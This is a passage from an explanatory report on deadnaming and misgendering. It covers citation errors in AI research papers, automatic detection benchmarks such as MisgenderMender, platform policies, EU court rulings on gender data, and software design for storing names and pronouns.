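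Authors can correct how their papers appear on their own profile, but not on a co-author's. Interviewees said they had nobody to contact and no policy to point to. In 2022, Queer in AI publicly asked Google Scholar to act and, according to Pranav and colleagues, received no reply.

Publishers seem to have more success with Google Scholar. ACL has a contact there who reloads corrected material, and Zhu reports that IEEE's arrangement with the service has a high success rate. These accounts are compatible with the interviewees' complaints, because reloading a publisher's copy of a paper does not remove copies elsewhere or help an author whose publisher has no such contact.

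### Counting naming errors in 106,410 papers

To measure how often citations get names wrong, Pranav and colleagues built software that works in stages:

1. It downloads papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. The 106,410 papers appeared at eight AI conferences or groups of conferences between 2019 and 2025.
2. It finds each reference list and splits every entry into authors, title, venue and year. The researchers trained this component on papers whose original bibliography files they had, which raised its F1 score from 0.89 to 0.96.
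3. It looks up each cited paper in three databases that let authors update their names: DBLP (an index of computer science), the ACL Anthology and arXiv.
4. It compares the names letter by letter, much as record-linkage software does, but counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one change.
5. It sorts the differences. A surname with a similarity below 0.5 counts as a different surname, and one between 0.5 and 0.9 as a typing error.

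If a reference credits Priya Shah and the database has Priya Whitlock, the software records a different surname. If the reference has "Whitlok", its similarity to "Whitlock" is 0.875, so the software records a typing error.

Three annotators then examined 3,000 randomly chosen discrepancies. They discarded 262 as false alarms or PDF-reading errors, which left 2,738. They agreed well on the type of error, with a chance-corrected score of 0.86. Mistakes in compound names, such as shortening "van den Berg" to "Berg", accounted for 27.5% of the errors, typing errors for 24.0% and nicknames for 23.8%. Deadnames accounted for 1.5%, or about 41 cases.

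### Do visible policies reduce errors?

Pranav and colleagues compared conferences that have visible, accessible name-change policies with those that do not. They counted a policy as visible if the proceedings or website described it and linked to the process, and as accessible if authors could start a change without other people's approval and without publicly giving a reason. NeurIPS and three conferences or groups that publish in the ACL Anthology met both criteria, while AAAI, ICLR, ICML and FAccT did not. ACM's policy covers FAccT, but the conference doesn't mention it on its website or in its proceedings.

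The first group had 899 errors per 1,000 papers and the second had 996. A test on the individual errors gives a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. But the test treats errors as independent, although authors copy references from one another. Also, conferences adopt the policies, and there are only eight conferences.

The researchers ranked the conferences by error rate and got a p-value of 0.057. There are 70 ways to divide eight conferences into two groups of four, and in four of them the policy group would do at least as well as it did (4 ÷ 70 = 0.057). Counting differences in both directions, not just the expected one, doubles the p-value to 0.114.

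The gap also shrinks to 17.1 against 18.1 when the researchers count errors per 1,000 citations. They call this difference negligible in practice, and the conference-level p-value rises to 0.171. The totals per 1,000 papers are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which eight types of error add up to at least 1,278 per 1,000 papers for every conference and period, perhaps because one citation can contain several errors.

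The breakdown by error type gives a further reason to doubt that the policies caused the difference. In 2024 and 2025, ICML papers had 494 errors in compound surnames per 1,000 papers, compared with 154 at the main ACL conference. ICML had fewer errors involving completely different surnames, the category closest to a name change, with 196 compared with 285. A name change policy has no obvious effect on whether someone shortens "van den Berg". The ACL Anthology's ready-made citation files, which authors can paste into their papers, are a more likely explanation. Pranav and colleagues credit supporting infrastructure as well as policies.

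The comparison covers papers from 2019 onwards, but NeurIPS adopted its policy in about 2022 and ACL in 2023. The group "with policies" therefore includes several years of papers published before those policies existed.

### The fall in deadnaming

The most striking result is the number of deadnames in citations per 1,000 papers:

| Year | Deadnames per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 25.3 |
| 2020 | 14.7 |
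| 2021 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 2.5 |

The rate fell by 92% between 2019 and 2024. About 85% of that fall had happened by 2021, before NeurIPS and ACL had policies. Pranav and colleagues also credit earlier work that fits the timing better, including the citation checks ACL developed in 2021 and Queer in AI's campaigning.

Part of the fall may come from the method. The software compares old reference lists with the names that databases show now, and the paper describes no adjustment for when an author changed name. Suppose Mara changed her name in 2022. A 2019 paper that credits Martin Feldkamp used the only name she had published under by then, but the software flags the citation because DBLP now lists her as Mara. A 2024 paper is flagged only if it uses an outdated name. Even if every citing author had always switched to new names immediately, the count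 would still fall from 2019 onwards.

To protect people's privacy, the annotators could not look anyone up, so they identified deadnames by a rule of thumb. Under the instructions in the paper's appendix, they were to mark a deadname mainly when the surnames matched and the first names differed but began with the same letter, and to skip uncertain cases. This rule would catch Martin and Mara Feldkamp but miss Tobias and Nadia Brandt. Many trans interviewees had kept their initials to make citations easier to connect, which fits the rule. It could also count a mix-up between two colleagues, such as Daniel and David Osei, or a name change unrelated to gender, as a deadname.

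The sample also contains only 41 deadnames over seven years, about six a year, so the rise from 1.9 to 2.5 in 2025 could easily be chance. Pranav and colleagues do not explain how they turned these cases into yearly rates, and simple scaling cannot reproduce all of them. At roughly one error per paper, the software must have flagged about 100,000 discrepancies, so each annotated one represents about 33. NeurIPS had 4,494 papers in 2024, so a single deadname from that conference in the sample would imply about 7 per 1,000 papers, but the reported rate is 0.5.

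One interviewee independently said that citations using her old name had declined for years, which supports the downward trend. The size of the decline is much less certain than it might appear from the 92% figure.

### References written by AI

The same interviewee said citations using her deadname had begun to increase again, which she attributed to researchers having language models write their references. One participant described a model learning from about 15,000 citations under the old name and 100 papers under the new one. Another found 22 instances of their work, all under their deadname, in data made public through a lawsuit against OpenAI.

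These reports are plausible, since models tend to repeat the names that dominate their training text, but they do not show how often this happens. The slight rise in 2025 is too small to count as confirmation. Pranav and colleagues tested no model, but they cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented up to 55% of its references and GPT-4 up to 18%. Those models are several generations old, and a newer one can look the paper up in a database.

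Of the errors the annotators examined, 1.7% were citations of the wrong person or of a paper that doesn't exist. Pranav and colleagues consider these errors consistent with AI-written references, though people also confuse researchers who share a surname.

Publishers have had another reason to check references since 2026, when arXiv introduced penalties for authors whose papers contain incorrect ones. The penalties prompted Lechowicz to release a checking tool in *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era*.

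### Reference checkers

Queer in AI built a tool that checks citations for outdated names, which Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) describe in *Queer In AI*. An author submits a PDF, and the tool looks up each cited title in the ACL Anthology, DBLP and arXiv. If the cited author list differs from the database, the tool suggests a correction, so it catches missing co-authors as well as deadnames. ACL built it into the system that authors use to submit the final versions of their papers.

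Pranav and colleagues have released a newer open-source checker that authors and publishers can run, based on the software from their study. It reads the references from a PDF, queries the databases and lists the differences for the user to review. Of the 3,000 discrepancies annotators examined, 8.7% were false alarms. An author would get roughly one warning per paper, which would take a few minutes to check by hand.

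Both tools depend on the databases. If Mara hasn't updated her name in DBLP, or publishes in a field that these three databases barely cover, a checker can't detect that her name has changed. It also can't correct the references in papers that have already been published.

A warning that shows Mara's name next to Martin's can also out her, since the citing author may work out why the names differ. Pranav and colleagues say that a checker can report a discrepancy without revealing the name change, and deadnames are so rare among naming errors that a general message such as "the author list differs from the database" would not single her out. The citing author will still see a new first name when making the correction, but that tells only one person, while an uncorrected reference shows the old name to every reader of the paper.

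## Detecting and correcting deadnaming automatically

A citation checker can look up a paper's authors in a public database, but most writing about people can't be checked this way. To find deadnaming in a video comment or a biography written by a chatbot, a program needs a profile that lists the person's current name, former name, pronouns and the gendered words that suit them. It then decides whether the text deadnames or misgenders the person, and may also rewrite the text.

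The program needs the profile to recognize a deadname. Nothing in "Tobias Brandt was wonderful in the school play" shows that Tobias is Nadia Brandt's former name. Thousands of men are named Tobias, and the name looks the same whether or not a particular person still uses it. A better model would not help, because no general rule separates former names from current ones. The program has to get this information from a record or from Nadia herself.

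### Why searching for the old name is not enough

Once it has the profile, the simplest program flags every text that contains "Tobias". These invented examples show how it can go wrong:

| Text | Flagged? | Does it deadname Nadia? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tobias Brandt is on stage again tonight" (about Nadia) | Yes | Yes |
| "Tobias Brandt, the Munich dentist, has retired" | Yes | No, he is someone else |
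| "A man kept shouting 'Tobias' at Nadia until security removed him" | Yes | It reports deadnaming but repeats the name |
| "Toby Brandt fooled nobody" (about Nadia) | No | Yes |

The third example is hard even for people to judge. Annotators for *MisgenderMender*, the 2024 study that set out this task, labelled as harmless a post that quoted a celebrity's old name. But for a private person like Nadia, even a sympathetic report reveals the name to every reader.

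Lawyers sometimes have to print a former name because the events in a case happened before the name change. Transgender Map's *Deadnaming and transgender people* describes court papers that give both names, joined by "nka", for "now known as". A detector should not flag or correct former names used this way.

### What people wanted from such a tool

*MisgenderMender* first surveyed 33 adults in the United States who were not cisgender or had changed the gendered words they use for themselves. Most had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had experienced it in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text.

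More than three quarters of respondents wanted software to detect misgendering in every setting the survey listed, but they disagreed about what it should do next. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text. Only half wanted it on social media, where slightly more preferred to hide or delete the post. Some wanted to see the original and judge it themselves, and some thought editing other people's posts could violate free speech. Others wanted different settings for different contexts, such as correction in academic citations but not in job-search materials.

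Respondents also feared that a tool could out people, help someone target them, or mistakenly delete trans people's posts. Some pointed out that correcting a hostile writer's words would make that writer look like an ally. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through Queer in AI, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what trans and non-binary people in general want.

The researchers based their test on these answers. Software would only detect misgendering in social media posts, but would both detect and correct it in text written by language models.

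### The MisgenderMender scores

The test uses 30 public figures: ten non-binary people, ten trans men and ten trans women. The researchers took their birth names from Wikidata and treated any birth name that differed from the current name as a deadname. That rule would mislabel the birth name of someone who simply uses a stage name.

MisgenderMender contains 1,199 posts from X (formerly Twitter), 1,559 YouTube comments and 1,032 sentences that language models wrote in response to deliberately tricky prompts. Three crowd workers labelled each item. They found misgendering, which here includes deadnaming, in 6.8% of the posts, 22.0% of the comments and 25.5% of the generated sentences. These shares do not show how common misgendering is on either platform, because the researchers searched for old names as well as new ones.

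Two measures matter for a detector:

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all texts that misgender someone

Each cell below gives precision, then recall:

| Method | X posts | YouTube comments | Model-written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the profile and five worked examples | 53.5%, 75.3% | 80.5%, 90.6% | 42.7%, 80.6% |
| Search for the old name and wrong gendered words | 22.7%, 96.3% | 59.2%, 93.9% | 31.6%, 90.5% |
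| The same search with coreference resolution | 26.6%, 51.9% | 51.2%, 94.4% | 43.1%, 72.2% |
| Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity | 12.5%, 2.5% | 24.0%, 3.5% | 0%, 0% |

GPT-4 did best overall, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 62.6, 85.3 and 55.9 out of 100. Its accuracy on X posts was 93.9%, only slightly above the 93.2% that a program that never flagged anything would have reached. On the model-written sentences, its accuracy was 67.5%, below the 74.5% such a program would have reached.

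Perspective missed nearly everything because a post can deadname someone without using insulting words. GPT-4 flagged quotations, questions about which changing room a trans person should use, and sentences such as "I used to think of Nadia as a man, but I don't now".

On the X posts, GPT-4 found 61 of the 81 that misgendered someone and wrongly flagged 53 others. False alarms would be a much bigger problem on a real platform. If 100 out of 100,000 posts misgendered someone, the same error rates would produce about 75 correct flags and 4,700 wrong ones.

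Correction worked better than detection. GPT-4 fixed the misgendering in 97.0% of the sentences it edited and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A program that swapped words by rule fixed 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. Given "Some people think of Nadia as a man, but I disagree", the program would change "man" to "woman" and reverse the meaning. But both editors received only sentences that did misgender someone. In practice, the editor would also receive the detector's false alarms, which made up more than half of GPT-4's flags on this kind of text.

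These scores are out of date because GPT-4 is several generations old. Current models would probably be better at handling quotations and working out who a pronoun refers to, but nobody appears to have published scores for them on this dataset. For a newer benchmark, Kotek and colleagues had a model grade the rewritten texts but added a manual review.

### Safeguards in 42 languages

Developers can also try to prevent a model from misgendering people. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, wrote safeguards for 42 languages and dialects, each a set of instructions that a developer adds to the model's prompt. The researchers started from a style guide for inclusive writing, asked ten native speakers of each language how far they agreed with it, and revised it. German speakers were among the most divided,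 mainly over the asterisk in words such as *Kolleg\*innen* ("colleagues"). The revised German instructions tell the model to use it only if the user already has.

GPT-4o then summarised 20 invented meeting transcripts in each of 27 languages, with and without the safeguards, and three native speakers of each language judged the summaries. The share of summaries that assumed a gender the transcript had not given fell from 70% without the safeguards to 24% with them. Gender mistakes, such as "he" for a woman, fell from 26% to 14%, and summary quality rose slightly.

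The abstract describes the safeguards as very effective across all languages, but gender mistakes fell in only 54% of them. Human judges found slightly more gender mistakes with the safeguards in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. GPT-4o, which also judged the summaries, reported an improvement in all four, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the increases. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was only 0.14 on gender mistakes, compared with 0.42 on gender assumptions.

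The study did not test former names. If a company's software summarised an old recording in which colleagues call Nadia "Tobias", no general instruction would help, because the prompt would have to contain both names.

### Collecting deadnaming from seven million tweets

To study deadnaming as people actually write it, researchers need a large collection of examples. Senko and Voigt, in *Transgressing the binary*, gathered about seven million tweets about seven celebrities. Four of the celebrities had come out publicly as trans or non-binary, and two of those four had announced a new first name. The researchers searched for the old and new names and account handles, then removed tweets in six steps. The totals below add up the figures for each celebrity in an earlier presentation, Senko's *Transgressing the binary* (2022):

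| Step | Tweets left |
|---|---|
| All tweets collected | 7,066,000 |
| Remove repeats by the same author | 6,441,000 |
| Remove tweets without the person's name or handle | 5,995,000 |
| Remove tweets without a pronoun | 1,276,000 |
| Remove tweets whose pronoun seems to refer to someone else | 879,000 |
| Remove tweets that name anyone or anything else | 708,000 |
| Remove tweets that mention another account | 527,000 |

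Deadnames were counted after the second removal and wrong pronouns after the last. In the months after the two celebrities announced their new names, an average of 17.5% of tweets used the old ones. The rate settled almost at once and stayed level for months, so Twitter users as a group did not gradually learn the new names.

Even the strictest filtering left errors. About 7% of the pronouns in tweets about two cisgender celebrities were apparently wrong, although people rarely misgender cisgender celebrities. Many of the tweets with apparent errors quoted a singer's lyrics. The filters also do not distinguish hostile uses of an old name from news reports or quotations, so the 17.5% figure is not a rate of abuse.

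According to Senko's presentation, the odds of deadnaming were about 2.5 times as high in tweets containing words from the researchers' list of hate terms. The list includes "crazy" and "bizarre", which are not hateful in themselves. The link is useful evidence about motives but a poor basis for a detector, as Perspective's scores show.

### Who should hold the old names

A platform that wanted to block Nadia's old name everywhere would need a record that Nadia Brandt was formerly named Tobias, which is the fact she wants to keep private. Anyone who stole the file of these records could out everyone in it, and so could a government that demanded it.

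Storing a scrambled code for each deadname instead of the name itself gives little protection. The US name lists that gender researchers use contain only about 94,000 first names, and a thief who knew the scrambling method could encode them all in seconds and look for matches. Even if the list is secure, the detector can reveal names on it. Someone who suspects that Nadia Brandt is trans could post "Tobias Brandt", "Stefan Brandt" and so on until the platform hid one of them.

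Such a list poses much less risk to someone like Ines Calder, who was famous under her old name. This is partly why *MisgenderMender* covers only public figures who have been open about their gender, and it still asks that nobody use the data in a working system without those people's consent.

A tool on Nadia's own phone would not need the central list. She could enter her old name, and the phone would hide comments containing it. But everyone else would still see them, and anyone who picked up her phone might find the entry. For Maya, the sixteen-year-old who is not out to her parents, having them find it could be worse than seeing the comments.

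Another option is a writing assistant on the computer of a friend who already knows both names. It could underline the old name as the friend types, much as some survey respondents suggested. This would catch honest mistakes without revealing the old name to anyone new, but it would not stop hostile strangers from using it.

A platform could also wait for the target to complain, and learn a former name only when that person chooses to share it. But Nadia would then have to read the abuse and out herself to the company.

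### What the platforms prohibit

Twitter banned targeted misgendering and deadnaming of transgender people in 2018 (Fortune, 2023) and deleted the ban in April 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. The company had announced a policy update on 7 April without mentioning the deletion (Malleck, 2023).

The company, by then called X, brought back a weaker rule in early 2024 and soon narrowed it, as Engadget's *X walks back its misgendering policy after right-wing complaints* describes. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), X reduces the visibility of posts that purposefully use the wrong pronouns or a former name, but only "where required by local laws" and only after hearing from the target.

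Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. They now allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (quoted in Sugg, *Meta platforms ranked among worst for LGBTQ+ safety in new GLAAD report*). That April, a majority of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed decisions, agreed with Meta that two videos deliberately misgendering a trans woman and a trans girl could stay up because they did not incite violence or discrimination.

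GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026), which reviews published policies and not how well companies enforce them, gives the position on targeted deadnaming this year:

| Platform | Rule |
|---|---|
| TikTok | Prohibits it |
| X | Limits it where local law requires, after a report from the target, with weaker protection for public figures |
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | No explicit ban in the current rules |
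| YouTube | No explicit ban |

Software that enforced these rules would have to interpret their wording as well as recognise names. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg has a model judge test statements against 29 versions of nine platforms' hate rules. The model sometimes misreads short, broad rules. Under TikTok's 2023 rule, for example, it would remove a statement that Karg wrote as an example of acceptable criticism of immigration policy.

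### Harassment and free expression

The case for a ban is that deliberate deadnaming attacks a person. GLAAD argues that it can expose people to discrimination and violence, and its association with hate terms in the tweets Senko and Voigt studied fits that view. Tech Policy Press' *X's Updated Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* reports that users deadnamed well-known trans people to test X's 2024 rule, and that Musk then assured them X would not enforce it against them. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate study which found that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025, but that count is not specific to deadnaming.

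Opponents see the bans as taking sides in a political argument. Catholic News Agency reports that Twitter's old rule had restricted critics of the transgender movement. Riley (2024) writes that Musk dropped the rule after complaints from users whom Twitter had banned for such views. Opponents argue that a person who believes sex cannot change expresses that belief in choosing a name or pronoun, and that a platform should not force them to say otherwise.

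Automatic enforcement also raises a practical objection, which trans people share. A detector that mistakes reports of deadnaming for attacks would hide Nadia's own post about being deadnamed. GLAAD, which also criticises platforms for wrongly removing LGBTQ content, recommends using AI only to flag posts for human review.

GLAAD also wants X to stop requiring a report from the target, and it wants platforms to store less data about users' gender identity. Platforms could do both for Ines, because any moderator can look up her old name. The two demands conflict for Nadia, because a moderator with neither a complaint nor a stored record cannot know that "Tobias" refers to her.

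The free-expression argument is also much weaker in Nadia's case. People can say what they believe about gender without publishing a private person's former name. X already lists privacy violations among the content it removes. A platform could treat disclosing a private person's former name as a privacy violation without first settling the argument about gender.

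## Handling names without assuming gender or permanence

A platform can hide Nadia Brandt's old name only if it stores that name, and other organisations have reasons to keep it too. Her bank, for example, needs to know that the Tobias Brandt who opened an account in 2016 and the Nadia Brandt who uses it now are the same customer. The harm a stored name can do depends largely on choices developers make before anyone signs up, such as which fields the system has, which staff can read them and who receives copies. Five choices would prevent many of the errors software makes with names, but each has a drawback.

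### Collect gender only if the task needs it

A system without a gender field cannot store the wrong gender or leak it. A shop that posts parcels needs a name and an address, and its software doesn't need to guess whether the customer is a man or a woman. But without a gender field, the shop can no longer write "Dear Ms Brandt" or count its female customers. A bank loses more, because without any record of gender it cannot check whether its lending software turns down women more often than men. It can use an occasional voluntary survey, stored apart from the customer files, to check this, though some people won't reply.

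In the European Union, this choice is partly a legal duty. The data minimisation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its purpose requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, applied this principle to titles in *Mousse* (2025). The case began when the association Mousse complained that SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made every customer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". France's data protection authority rejected the complaint, and the association went to court.

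The CJEU examined two of the limited grounds on which the GDPR allows processing without consent. One is that the data are necessary for a contract. The Court held that a company must show it could not achieve the main purpose of the contract without the data, so usefulness is not enough. A railway can greet everyone with a neutral polite phrase, and a wrong title would apparently make no difference to the journey. SNCF Connect also argued that some night-train carriages take passengers of only one gender and that staff may need to know the gender of disabled passengers they assist. The Court replied that the company could ask only those passengers for their gender.

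The other ground covers a company's legitimate interests, which can include marketing. The Court thought that customers' first names and surnames would be enough to personalise a message. It added that a company must tell customers which interest it is pursuing when it collects the data, and that customers' rights can outweigh that interest, particularly if there is a risk of discrimination over gender identity. SNCF Connect and the French government appealed to social custom, but the Court found that custom is not part of the test. The company also could not justify a compulsory question by saying that customers may object afterwards.

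The case then went back to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which decided it in July 2025 (*Association Mousse*, 2025). The court explains in *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory* that the company has to make the title optional because neither ticket sales nor identity checks on trains depend on it. Companies may still offer an optional title, since the CJEU considered only data that a company processes without consent.

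### Ask, and let people change the answer

If a task does need gender, the developer should first decide which fact it needs. A letter needs a form of address, a written summary needs pronouns, an equality report needs gender, and a clinic may need to know which organs a patient has. A single M/F field will be wrong for some people in at least one of these uses.

An open text box lets everyone describe their gender accurately, but somebody has to sort the answers before counting them and may misgender people in the process. Multiple-choice answers are easier to count, and Lockhart and colleagues' survey used a question that combined the two formats. People should be able to skip either kind of question, although this leaves gaps in the data. Reporting results for small groups may also out people to their colleagues, for example if an office of 30 people reports one non-binary employee.

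Forms are built on similar assumptions about names. Pranav and colleagues note that many South Indian researchers have no surname, so publishers' forms push them to enter their father's given name, which confuses readers about who did the work. One of their interviewees is cited with part of her Arabic name missing because her passport splits its English spelling in two. Using one box for the full name and another for what to call the person avoids both problems, but it makes it harder to sort names alphabetically and to exchange data with databases that expect two fields.

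People also need to be able to change their answers. The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) describes how Hungary gave an Iranian refugee status in 2014 on the basis of medical certificates stating that his gender identity was male, then entered him in its asylum register as female. The asylum authority required proof of surgery before correcting such entries.

In *Deldits* (Case C-247/23), the CJEU held that an authority must correct inaccurate data about gender identity in a public register. It may ask for relevant and reasonable evidence, but never for proof of surgery. According to extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a country also cannot limit the right to correction by citing its own specific laws or its lack of a procedure for recognising a person's gender.

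Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since read the ruling narrowly. A woman had asked the court to correct her "sex" entry in the population register, which said "male". Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, reports that the Kúria refused because the register copies this entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth. The court therefore considered the entry accurate, regardless of her current gender. Szabó, who advised her lawyer, replies that officials use the population register to identify people today, so an entry that doesn't match how a person lives makes the register less useful for that purpose. The birth registry could still record sex at birth.

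Szabó has the better argument, since the CJEU had already told Hungary that national law cannot limit the right to correction in this way. But the Kúria's reasoning depends on an ambiguity that developers can remove. "Sex" may mean the sex recorded at birth, the one on a person's current documents, or their gender, and an entry that is right for sex recorded at birth can be wrong for the other two. Developers should write down what each field records and when staff may use it.

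### Keep the identifier apart from the name

A persistent identifier, such as an arbitrary customer number, is a code that stays with a person whatever their name. Romania's personal identification numbers don't work this way because officials derive them from the sex and date of birth on the birth certificate. Someone who corrects either detail needs a new number, and records filed under the old number no longer match.

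*Mirin* (2024), a CJEU case given a fictitious name by the Court, concerned a Romanian man whose birth certificate and personal identification number both identified him as female. He moved to the United Kingdom in 2008 and also became a British citizen. In 2017 he changed his first name there by deed poll, a simple declaration, and in 2020 he obtained a certificate of his male gender identity. Romania refused to update his birth certificate unless he brought a new case in a Romanian court.

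The CJEU held that Romania must recognise a citizen's changes of first name and gender, made in the United Kingdom, without a new case. Each country still sets its own rules on names and gender, but it must accept a change that one of its citizens lawfully made while living in another member state. The United Kingdom still counted as a member state for this purpose when he made the changes. The Court reasoned that a man with different first names and genders on different documents runs a real risk of having to prove that his papers are genuine, which hinders his right to move around the EU.

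In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of a Bulgarian woman living in Italy who had asked Bulgaria's courts to amend her records. The CJEU's *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment of the gender* (2026) states that a country breaks EU law if it gives citizens who have exercised their freedom of movement no way to amend their gender data. Public databases in the EU therefore have to handle such changes, which is harder when identifiers are built from a name or a gender.

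Arbitrary numbers carry their own risk, because anyone who holds two datasets with the same number can join them. If Nadia's bank, clinic and old school all used one number for her, it would connect the name Tobias in the school's files to the name Nadia in the others. Giving her a different number in each organisation prevents this, but software that links records between organisations then has to compare names again, which causes errors.

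### Restrict the name history and correct the copies

Some organisations can delete an old name. A newsletter, for example, has no use for it, and a deleted name cannot leak. But a bank may still receive payments addressed to a customer's old name, so it needs to keep that name where few people can see it.

The bank can store every name a customer has used in a separate table, let only certain staff open it, and log who does so and why. The table should cover all customers and record no reason for a name change. Nadia's entry then sits among those of people who married or divorced, so having a second name reveals little about her. Anyone who opens the entry will still see a man's name followed by a woman's. Restricting access also slows staff down, and the log needs protection too, since it shows whose history people have looked up.

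Copies are harder to control. Pranav and colleagues describe publishers that correct a web page but leave the old name in the downloadable citation files, which citation managers such as Zotero and Mendeley then import. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell the recipients of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation therefore needs a list of everyone who received a copy. It also has to reapply corrections whenever it restores a backup, or the old name will come back.

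Each correction notice can reveal that a person has changed their name. Sending only the customer number and the new name reveals less than sending both names, though a recipient that still has the old record can compare the two names. In interviews by Pranav and colleagues, one researcher worried that poorly designed name-change procedures create more paper trails connecting old and new identities.

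### Let stated pronouns override the name

Software that gives Marcus Hale's name more weight than her stated pronouns will keep calling her "he", even though she uses "she". To avoid this, software should use the pronouns a person has stated for the setting in question. If there are none, it should repeat the name or rephrase the sentence, and guess from the name only where a mistake would do little harm and the reader could easily correct it.

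The prose will sometimes be clumsy, and the rule doesn't guarantee a correct result. Mewes and colleagues found that models make more mistakes with a person's pronouns when a text mentions other people, so a developer should repeat the declaration near the relevant passage and check the output. Translation needs more information, since a person who uses "they" in English hasn't said whether a French letter should describe them as *content* or *contente*. The sender has to ask.

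Declared pronouns can also out people, just as Maya's new name could if it appeared on a report sent home. Her school could let her choose different names and pronouns for lessons and for letters home, but staff would then have to pick the right ones for each new document, and one mistake could out her.

### One customer record in two designs

Suppose Nadia's bank uses a naive design. When Tobias Brandt opened an account in 2016, the software inferred a gender from the first name, chose a greeting to match, and built a customer key out of the name and the gender. In 2025 Nadia tells the bank her new name, and a clerk types it over the old one. The customer table changes like this:

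| | Customer key | First name | Surname | Gender | Letters begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | BRANDT-TOBIAS-M | Tobias | Brandt | M | Dear Mr Brandt |
| After | BRANDT-TOBIAS-M | Nadia | Brandt | M | Dear Mr Brandt |

The account table does not change:

| | Account | Customer key |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5512 | BRANDT-TOBIAS-M |
| After | 5512 | BRANDT-TOBIAS-M |

Nadia's letters still begin "Dear Mr Brandt", and any statement that prints the key shows her deadname. The clerk could instead create a new customer, BRANDT-NADIA-F. That would correct the greeting, but account 5512 and nine years of payments would still belong to the old customer, who would appear to have stopped banking. Rerunning the gender software on Nadia's new first name would also correct her greeting, but it wouldn't help Marcus Hale, whose name hasn't changed.

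The improved design has no gender field and uses an arbitrary number. These are its customer and account tables:

| | Customer number | Name shown | Pronouns | Letters begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70413 | Tobias Brandt | Not given | Hello Tobias Brandt |
| After | 70413 | Nadia Brandt | She/her | Hello Nadia Brandt |

| | Account | Customer number |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5512 | 70413 |
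| After | 5512 | 70413 |

The restricted table of names gains a row:

| | Customer number | Name | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70413 | Tobias Brandt | 2016 | |
| After | 70413 | Tobias Brandt | 2016 | 2025 |
| After | 70413 | Nadia Brandt | 2025 | |

A last table lists the organisations that hold a copy of her details, without the names themselves:

| | Recipient | Customer number | Has the current name? |
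|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Card printer | 70413 | Yes |
| Before | Credit agency | 70413 | Yes |
| After | Card printer | 70413 | Yes, confirmed |
| After | Credit agency | 70413 | No, correction sent |

The accounts stay connected to Nadia because they never depended on her name. The bank now has to maintain four tables instead of two, and someone has to follow up with the credit agency. Until the agency replies, a lender that consults it will still see the name Tobias, which the bank's design cannot prevent.

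### Drawing names from ORCID

ORCID, a non-profit organisation, gives researchers a persistent identifier and a profile that they control. Pranav and colleagues recommend that conferences require an ORCID identifier from every author who submits a paper. They also propose that publishers move from PDFs to web pages that fetch each author's name from ORCID each time a reader opens the page. DBLP, the computer science index, already connects its records to ORCID.

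Suppose the pages for Mara Feldkamp's 20 papers stored her identifier instead of her name. She could change her name once in her ORCID profile, and all 20 pages would show the new one. If the papers citing her work also stored identifiers in their reference lists, the 1,000 references to her work would change too, without anyone having to ask the citing authors, which is far more than any publisher's name-change policy achieves.

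The proposal covers only pages that work this way, so PDFs that readers have already downloaded would keep the old name, as would papers by people who never registered with ORCID. A publisher would need a stored copy of each name in case ORCID is unreachable, and the copy could go out of date. Anyone who broke into Mara's profile could rename her everywhere at once. Some of the interviewees fear that publishers will withdraw name-change policies as politics turns against them. Drawing names from ORCID would make authors less dependent on each publisher's goodwill but more dependent on a single organisation.

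An identifier can also out its owner. If an old PDF prints Mara's ORCID number beside the name Martin Feldkamp, a reader who follows the number finds a page about Mara. A publisher should therefore replace the old PDFs before it starts drawing names from ORCID, or at the same time.

### Fraud and legal checks

People sometimes change names to escape debts, so a lender has good reason to check. The GDPR's introductory text, which the CJEU quotes in *Mousse*, accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. Giving a fraud team access to old names can pass that test, but showing those names to every employee who answers the phone could not.

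Software can do most of the checking without showing anyone a name. Suppose the bank checks loan applicants against a list of people who have defaulted. The program can compare every name in the restricted table with that list and report only "no match" or "possible match". If 2% of applicants produce a possible match, trained staff need to see the former names of only those applicants.

New customers are harder to check because the bank has no history to search. It can ask all applicants whether they have used other names, which treats Nadia and a newly married Priya Whitlock alike, but Nadia then has to out herself to get an account. The bank can limit the harm by looking at the document that connects her names and recording that staff have seen it, without keeping a copy, though it will then have less evidence if someone later disputes the check.

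### Medical records

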